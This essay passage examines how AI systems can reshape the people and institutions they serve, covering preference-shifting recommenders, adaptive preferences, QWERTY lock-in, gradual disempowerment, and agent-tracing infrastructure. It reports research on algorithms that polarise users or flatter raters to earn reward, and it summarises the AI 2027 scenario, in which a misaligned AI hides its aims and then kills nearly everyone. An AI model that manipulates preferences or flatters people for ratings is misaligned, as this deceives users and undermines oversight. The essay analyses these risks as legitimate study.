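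A company can't discover the problem by checking a stable model against its current users because, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, the data that the model brings about can't refute it. Retraining isn't even guaranteed to find a model that is good by the company's own standard. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error.

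A model's influence can be good even when it makes the model's prediction wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model that predicts an illness early enough for doctors to prevent it. If they succeed, the prediction turns out false, but the outcome is better. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in the field mostly look for models that work well on the data that results from using them. Good performance on that data doesn't show whether people wanted to be influenced.

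### Making users easier to please

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable, as well as by learning what they like. He thought that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so an algorithm can get more clicks by making users more extreme. He believed that this was already happening and had done serious political damage.

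For this to work, the algorithm has to plan ahead. One that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to lose a click today in exchange for a more predictable user next month. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) argues that systems trained to get the best long-run results do have an incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

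*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulation in which a learning algorithm consistently polarised its simulated users with its early recommendations, which made its later ones succeed more often. This shows that an algorithm can learn to do this without anyone telling it to. But the researchers had decided how the simulated users would respond, so the result doesn't show how easily real people change.

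Experiments with real people have given mixed results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a custom-built copy of YouTube, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the last video, while for others the recommendations were evenly split. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their opinions.

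But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from years of use or on a few vulnerable people.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer test on a real platform. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to seven weeks of either the algorithm's feed or posts in chronological order. There were 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. People who switched to the algorithm used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. Those who switched the algorithm off didn't move back. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, explains that they kept following accounts they had begun to follow under the algorithm. The experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported.

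This may explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, in which people only switched an algorithm off, found little effect on political attitudes. The algorithm could already have changed those attitudes before it was switched off.

The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but it doesn't confirm Russell's explanation. The algorithm may have promoted posts that got a reaction, and the change in opinion may have been a side effect. To confirm his claim, researchers would have to show that users became easier to predict and that the algorithm chose those posts for that reason. His argument about incentives is sound for systems that plan ahead, but the large political effects he described remain unproven.

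More clicks don't necessarily mean happier users either. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the feeds of 715 American users and describes engagement as at best an indirect guide to the values people say they hold.

### Which version of a person counts?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether an algorithm is aligned if it has changed what someone wants and that person is now satisfied.

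AI researchers often model a decision-maker as choosing actions to maximize total reward, with one fixed rule for scoring each action. Carroll and colleagues let that rule depend on a person's state of mind, which the AI system's actions can change. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times, and somebody has to decide which scores count.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one at +100. If the system counts each exposure by Bob's opinion at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes this total over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

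Using only Bob's original opinion would protect him here. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Fulfilling a person's original wishes can also turn out badly. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet. His AI assistant gets him to become one, and he finds that he hates it.

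Another option is to judge the system by the opinions Bob would have had without it. This avoids rewarding the system for converting him, but it also rules out helping him to want better things than he would have by himself, as a good teacher or therapist does. A very cautious rule would let the system act only if every version of Bob agreed that the result was at least as good as having no system, but in Bob's case this rule would not allow any action.

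Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. They also point out that a common way of training chatbots resembles letting the final version of a person decide, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding something.

Still, people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. Carroll and colleagues hope that AI assistants can reach similarly acceptable compromises. That is plausible for one assistant and one person who talk often, but a company that runs an assistant may earn more by changing what the person wants, and a friend usually doesn't.

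### The fox and the grapes

People can also change their preferences without anyone trying to influence them. The social theorist Jon Elster begins *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox's welfare depends only on whether he gets what he wants, he has lost nothing. Elster thought this was a serious problem for that view of welfare, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't reach them. Philosophers call a preference formed this way an adaptive preference.

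Elster distinguished this from learning. If someone lowered the vine, the fox in the fable would probably want the grapes again, but a fox who had eaten them and found them sour would still dislike them.

Suppose a woman stops asking her voice assistant for Welsh songs because it never understands the titles. After a year, she says she wants only English songs. The company's records show fewer failed requests, although its software hasn't changed. If the company then improves the software and she starts asking for Welsh songs again, her preference for English songs was adaptive. If she doesn't, she may have come to like English songs better, or she may never have noticed the improvement.

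An organisation's aims can also change to fit the system, which Winner calls reverse adaptation. In both cases, fewer complaints are poor evidence of alignment, because people may have stopped asking for what the system can't do.

### The case for mutual adjustment

Some researchers think that people and AI systems should adjust to each other. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and found that researchers often treat alignment as a one-way process in which AI systems adjust to fixed human goals. Shen and colleagues propose adding a second process, which they call "aligning humans to AI".

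The idea is less alarming than its name, because it includes helping people to understand AI systems, work with them, adapt to them and criticise them. A nurse who learns when to distrust an AI system's diagnosis has adjusted to the system without adopting its judgement. Shen and colleagues also keep human values as the goal, and argue that those values will change as people use AI, so a system that once matched them may stop doing so. This is a good reason to keep checking a system after its release, but it doesn't show which changes in people's values are welcome.

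Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, tried to measure the benefit of mutual adjustment. An AI system had to cross a small grid full of obstacles but could see only the squares around it. Its partner could see the whole map, and the two communicated with a small set of signals. They reached the goal 85.5 per cent of the time when both could adjust, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI system could.

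The "human" partner was another program, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond. The version in which only the AI system adjusted also lacked several other features, including a component that guided the partner, and the lack of any of these could explain part of the difference. Li and Song's tests of variations on their system are also hard to reconcile with the main result, since the best variation succeeded only 15.6 per cent of the time.

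Their method does contain a useful idea. It gives each side a budget for how far its behaviour may move from where it started, and a penalty applies beyond that:

penalty = *λ* × max(0, distance moved − budget)

Here *λ* sets how heavily the excess counts. With separate budgets, a designer has to state openly how much adjustment the system may require of people. But the method doesn't specify who should set the budgets or whether they should be equal, so a designer could give the person nine times the machine's budget and still describe the result as mutual.

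Equal distances wouldn't guarantee fairness either, because the formula measures how much behaviour changes, not how much the change matters to the person. Someone might happily learn fifty new commands but resent having to hide an accent.

The two sides also differ in ways that more money can't change. An engineer can restore a model to last month's version from a file, which nobody can do for its users. The company decides when to release a new version, and its users then have to adjust again. For example, Waymo alone decided to make its cars more assertive, and pedestrians had to get used to it.

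### Tests of an acceptable adjustment

A deployer could ask people for informed consent before they use a system. This works well when they can understand the change in advance, as they could with a new alphabet for a handheld computer. It works less well when the system may change what they want. Derek, for example, would happily have agreed to become a poet. Consent from users also doesn't cover pedestrians and others who never agreed to the change.

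Asking people afterwards whether they approve has the opposite weakness. They now know what the change is like, but the change may have caused their approval. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, is glad that the system converted him. Strong influence can therefore pass this test more easily than weak influence, which might leave someone dissatisfied enough to object.

Being able to refuse a change gives people some protection, whatever they think of the change, but only if they can refuse without losing much, which job applicants rarely can. People also have to notice the change before they can refuse it. A user can close an app, but each recommendation may look harmless, and nothing on the screen shows that the next video will begin to change the user's politics. Some people will also freely accept a change that harms them.

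If people can easily reverse a change, mistakes do less damage. But reversibility is a poor measure of whether a change is good. Hardly anyone can unlearn how to read, and few people would want to. The option to reverse a change may also fail to undo its effects, as it did for the X users who switched off the algorithm but kept following the accounts it had led them to. Someone whose preferences have changed may see no reason to go back.

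A company can also measure how well its system works for people who haven't adjusted to it. In the news app example, this would show that the app's guesses for those people were still right only 70 per cent of the time. This is the best of these tests for finding out whether the software improved or the users changed.

Testing a system only on people it hasn't affected would be too harsh on tools that are worth learning. Palm's handwriting alphabet took a few minutes to learn, and judging it only by the first minute would miss why people liked it. The test also measures a system's ability better than its aims, since a system might be equally good at selling gambling to new and experienced users. And once nearly everyone has used a system, a company may struggle to find people the system hasn't affected. The company could keep a random group of users on neutral recommendations, but they would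 still be influenced by talking to everyone else.

Since the tests fail in different cases, it makes sense to combine them. When people have to learn something new, such as an alphabet, it may be enough to give them an easy way to refuse and to record how long they take to learn it. If a system could change what people want, its deployer should also ask them what they want before release and keep the answers. The deployer could ask again a year later and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't used the system.

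Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a reason for settling the standard beforehand. If people decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm "unintended", and no one can test the charge of misalignment. But he warns of "performative target shift", in which a system changes the values by which people will judge it. He notes that others have proposed aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process instead of with a fixed set of values. He finds this more plausible, but says people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

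People may change their minds for good reasons, so an old record of their wishes shouldn't bind them forever. A school might decide that essays are a poor way to test chemistry, and would think so even if it had a machine that could read them. But if it dropped essays only because its machine couldn't score them, calling that machine aligned with the school's values would be misleading, even though the two now match. Teachers may not know which of these reasons led them to drop essays. Language models can now read essays, so the school could try one and see whether the teachers want essays back.

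## Could a world arranged for AI be changed back?

A school that dropped essays because its AI system couldn't score them could bring them back next year if its teachers still knew how to mark them, but after twenty years many of those teachers would have retired.

Money, like lost skills, can keep an arrangement in place after people stop wanting it. A city that has fenced off a road for driverless cars can't recover the cost of the fence. Keeping the fence takes only maintenance, while reopening the road means paying for demolition and new crossings. Shared standards also make an arrangement harder to abandon. A bank that wanted to drop magnetic numbers from its cheques would have to persuade every other bank to accept cheques without them.

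People who gain from an arrangement also defend it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines AI entrepreneurs and everyone whose job depends on AI companies joining together to protect the industry and make people rely on it more.

Economists call the result lock-in, meaning that an arrangement persists because leaving it has become too expensive or difficult, even if a better one exists. Laws may be easier to change than infrastructure. For example, the American states that loosened their jaywalking rules still have the wide roads.

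### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David, the economist who wrote about electric factories, told its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Around 1870, the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal bars that printed the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival manufacturers were finding ways to avoid the jams. One rival layout, Ideal, had ten letters in its home row that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

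David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the start. Touch typists memorized a layout and needed a keyboard that matched it. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine gave typists more reason to learn the layout. Typists couldn't easily relearn, but manufacturers could now change a keyboard cheaply. The layout had been designed around a machine's defect, but makers of machines without that defect copied it because people had already learned it.

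David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw makes the same colour more likely next time. Suppose the chance that a new typist learns a layout is proportional to the square of the number who already use it. With two QWERTY typists and one Ideal typist, the next will learn QWERTY with probability 4/5. If she does, the probability rises to 9/10 for the typist after her, and then to 16/17 if that typist also learns QWERTY. If she learns Ideal instead, the two layouts are level. In this model one layout eventually takes over, but a few early choices can decide which, and nobody can tell at the start which it will be.

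This explains how a layout could win without being the best, but it doesn't show that QWERTY is worse. To argue that it is, David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Liebowitz and Margolis found serious flaws in the Navy's test, and that a US government study in 1956 found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call the belief that QWERTY is inefficient a misconception.

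The Navy's figure is also hard to reconcile with David's own account. He argued that employers had little reason to retrain typists who could take the skill to another firm. That makes sense if retraining costs $2,000, saves $500 a year, and typists usually leave after three years. But few typists leave within ten days, so if the Navy was right that employers would recover the cost that quickly, thousands of them were ignoring an easy profit.

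In a later paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David showed that an outcome can depend on early accidents without being a market failure. So anyone who says people are trapped in an arrangement made for AI has to show both that leaving it is expensive and that a better one exists.

People can also abandon a shared standard if they act together. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, railways are reluctant to change their gauge, the distance between their rails, unless neighbouring lines do the same. But the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and a single standard later replaced them.

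### When institutions stop needing people

A poor keyboard layout at worst slows typists somewhat. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a far more serious kind of lock-in, in which people permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even though no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that these institutions give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer the institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the researchers think the institutions' need for people may matter even more. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need workers and customers. In America, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy.

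If AI systems do the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer has a replacement ready. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government might build automated weapons that fire on command.

AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing goals that are already harmful, such as keeping users hooked on an app. Problems in one institution can spread to others, for example when companies that have replaced their workers spend the profits on lobbying. Government support for everyone who has lost a job can also backfire, because it can leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. At the end of this process, people can't control resources or influence decisions, and they may even struggle to get food and energy.

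This can happen without anyone intending it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a similar loss as building up from many local, often rational decisions to delegate.

Accommodating AI can mean rearranging an organisation's work so that it no longer needs people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might write laws to suit machines instead of human readers. Denmark's digital-ready laws are a much milder step in that direction. Suppose 500 officials decide welfare claims, and a minister orders them to reject applicants from a town that voted against the government. Some would refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If parliament has rewritten the rules so that software can decide every claim, a few administrators could carry out the order overnight. But some of the officials may have been prejudiced or careless, so applicants may get fairer decisions from the software in years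 when no minister gives such an order.

Many accommodations don't remove people in this way. Hospital porters can still push trolleys after a ramp is built for a robot, and clerks can still read the magnetic numbers on cheques. It is therefore worth asking whether people could still do the job after any given change, and whether they could still refuse to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument by citing rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

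### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, doubts that humanity would gradually lose power to AI systems. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are human. So he expects a few people to become extremely powerful, unless the AI systems are misaligned. He finds it hard to see why the dozens of people running the leading governments and AI companies would let competition take away their power when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

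Defenders of the paper reply that owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the taxes it collects. Critics answer that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since their opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II. The example shows that a ruler can end up with power in name only, but it is poor evidence that a ruler can lose real power without noticing.

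For most people, this disagreement makes little practical difference. Someone who owns no shares and whose work nobody needs loses influence whether it passes to AI systems or to a few hundred rich people. The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy, because making AI systems obey their owners would not limit the owners' power.

Jedlička objects that in scenarios of this kind people only look on, without organised resistance, and every feedback loop makes things worse. He points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Resistance does seem likely, but he concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect. Screenwriters had bargaining power in their 2023 strike because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power.

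Losing power may not always be bad. In a reply to Kulveit's (2025) forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and few people regret it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history as a warning that owning capital may not protect people, since English landowners began in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Other people gained the power that landowners lost, but if everyone lost power to AI systems, whether anybody gained would depend on whether those systems have interests that count.

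Davidson also argues, correctly, that a gradual problem leaves time to respond and that people will understand it better once it has begun. But responding may become harder in the meantime. QWERTY would have been easy to replace in 1880, but by 1895 the industry was standardising on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills as soon as they think AI will take over the work, which may be years before it can. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people who no longer make decisions lose the ability to challenge them. The paper argues for this effect without measuring it, but an employer could test it by having staff do the work without AI once a year.

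*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By this standard, a country that relies on AI to collect its taxes isn't permanently disempowered if it could still train people to do it.

### Zones for robots

Governments could try to limit what people give up by keeping machines in separate places. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes the United States and China creating special economic zones for robot factories in 2028. An AI system acts as central planner, and the governments waive much of the usual regulation. Human workers move in for the high pay and build the factories, following the system's detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a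 month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, described a hopeful version in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), in which most people's lives stay largely the same while robot factories in nearby zones make everything they need. In the scenario's darker ending, the zones fill up and the AI system easily gets permission to expand into places where people live, then kills nearly everyone a few months later.

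That ending assumes that a company builds superintelligent AI by the end of 2027 without discovering the AI's real aims, and that governments follow the AI's advice. It also assumes that the robot economy doubles in about a year or less. Its reference point for this growth is that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make car factories, and it buys its steel and chips from elsewhere.

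If growth were that fast, the boundary would soon come under pressure. Zones that covered 1 per cent of a country and doubled in area every year would fill it in less than seven years. A successful zone could also provide a government with income that requires hardly any citizens, as an oilfield does for a rentier state.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar also consider how fast such an economy could grow. Readers challenged some of their assumptions, and one argued that they might have greatly underestimated how much AI-directed workers could produce. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories build things atom by atom. They also discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an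 advantage. Such governments could presumably clear land and waive rules with less opposition, which would put pressure on countries that ask residents first.

No government has created a zone like those in AI 2027, because no AI system yet plans an industrial economy. Real zones for robots have been much more modest. In 2003, for example, Japan's government approved one in Fukuoka Prefecture where researchers could test robots on public streets.

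### Rules and records for AI agents

Most AI agents will work among people rather than in separate zones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems that would link an agent's actions to a person or organisation, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harm.

Suppose a company's AI agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of ten. If the order carries an identifier linked to the company, the seller knows whom to ask. A liability rule settles who pays for the mistake. If the payment system holds large orders for a day, the company can cancel before the seller ships anything. But the seller may have turned away other customers by then, and if an agent sends a confidential email by mistake, it can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

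*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tests a way to trace an agent without registering every agent in advance. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that runs the agent's model then searches its records for the canary to find the account responsible. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to hide. The researchers used canaries that survive rewording against people who were trying to hide, and filtering these out made the agent worse at its task. The method still depends on the company keeping records and agreeing to search them.

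These systems would help people hold somebody responsible, but they wouldn't preserve the skills or the bargaining power that people lose when agents replace them. They could also create their own lock-in. Chan and colleagues expect agent infrastructure to become as indispensable as HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. Once thousands of banks and shops depend on a payment system for agents, adding a way to cancel payments would require all of them to change, so it would be much easier to include one at the start.

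### Keeping a way back

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and keeping laws understandable to people. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary fixes, because companies will look for ways around them and countries that adopt them may fall behind. Smaller safeguards can still keep individual changes reversible.

An organisation can keep a human alternative to its automated service, as Danish authorities must for people who can't use digital services, but the alternative has to be good enough to use. If the website takes a minute and the telephone queue takes three hours, few people will choose the telephone, and officials may then cite the low demand as a reason to close the phone line.

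Going back is much easier when the old method is still simple, as it was for voting in the Netherlands. Nearly all Dutch voters were using voting computers when campaigners showed in 2006 that an attacker could tamper with them. The government withdrew the machines, and voters returned to marking paper ballots with a red pencil. Volunteers can learn to count paper ballots in an evening, but a hospital that had stopped training radiologists would need many years to replace them.

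Governments can also give special rules an expiry date. In 2020, the US road-safety agency exempted the company Nuro from some vehicle standards so that it could build driverless delivery vehicles without mirrors, which only a human driver needs. The exemption lasted two years and covered at most 5,000 vehicles. When a rule has an expiry date, the company has to justify keeping it, and residents don't have to campaign for its repeal. The cap also makes the exemption easier to end, because a company with a million vehicles on the road would find it much easier to get a renewal.

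Trials with published results let people judge a change before they depend on it, as Japan's trial of a priority lane for trucks did. A trial is more convincing if it ends before people decide whether to adopt the change. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre for seven months in 2006, published the effects, and ended the charge before holding a referendum. Residents had seen their streets with and without the charge when they voted to bring it back.
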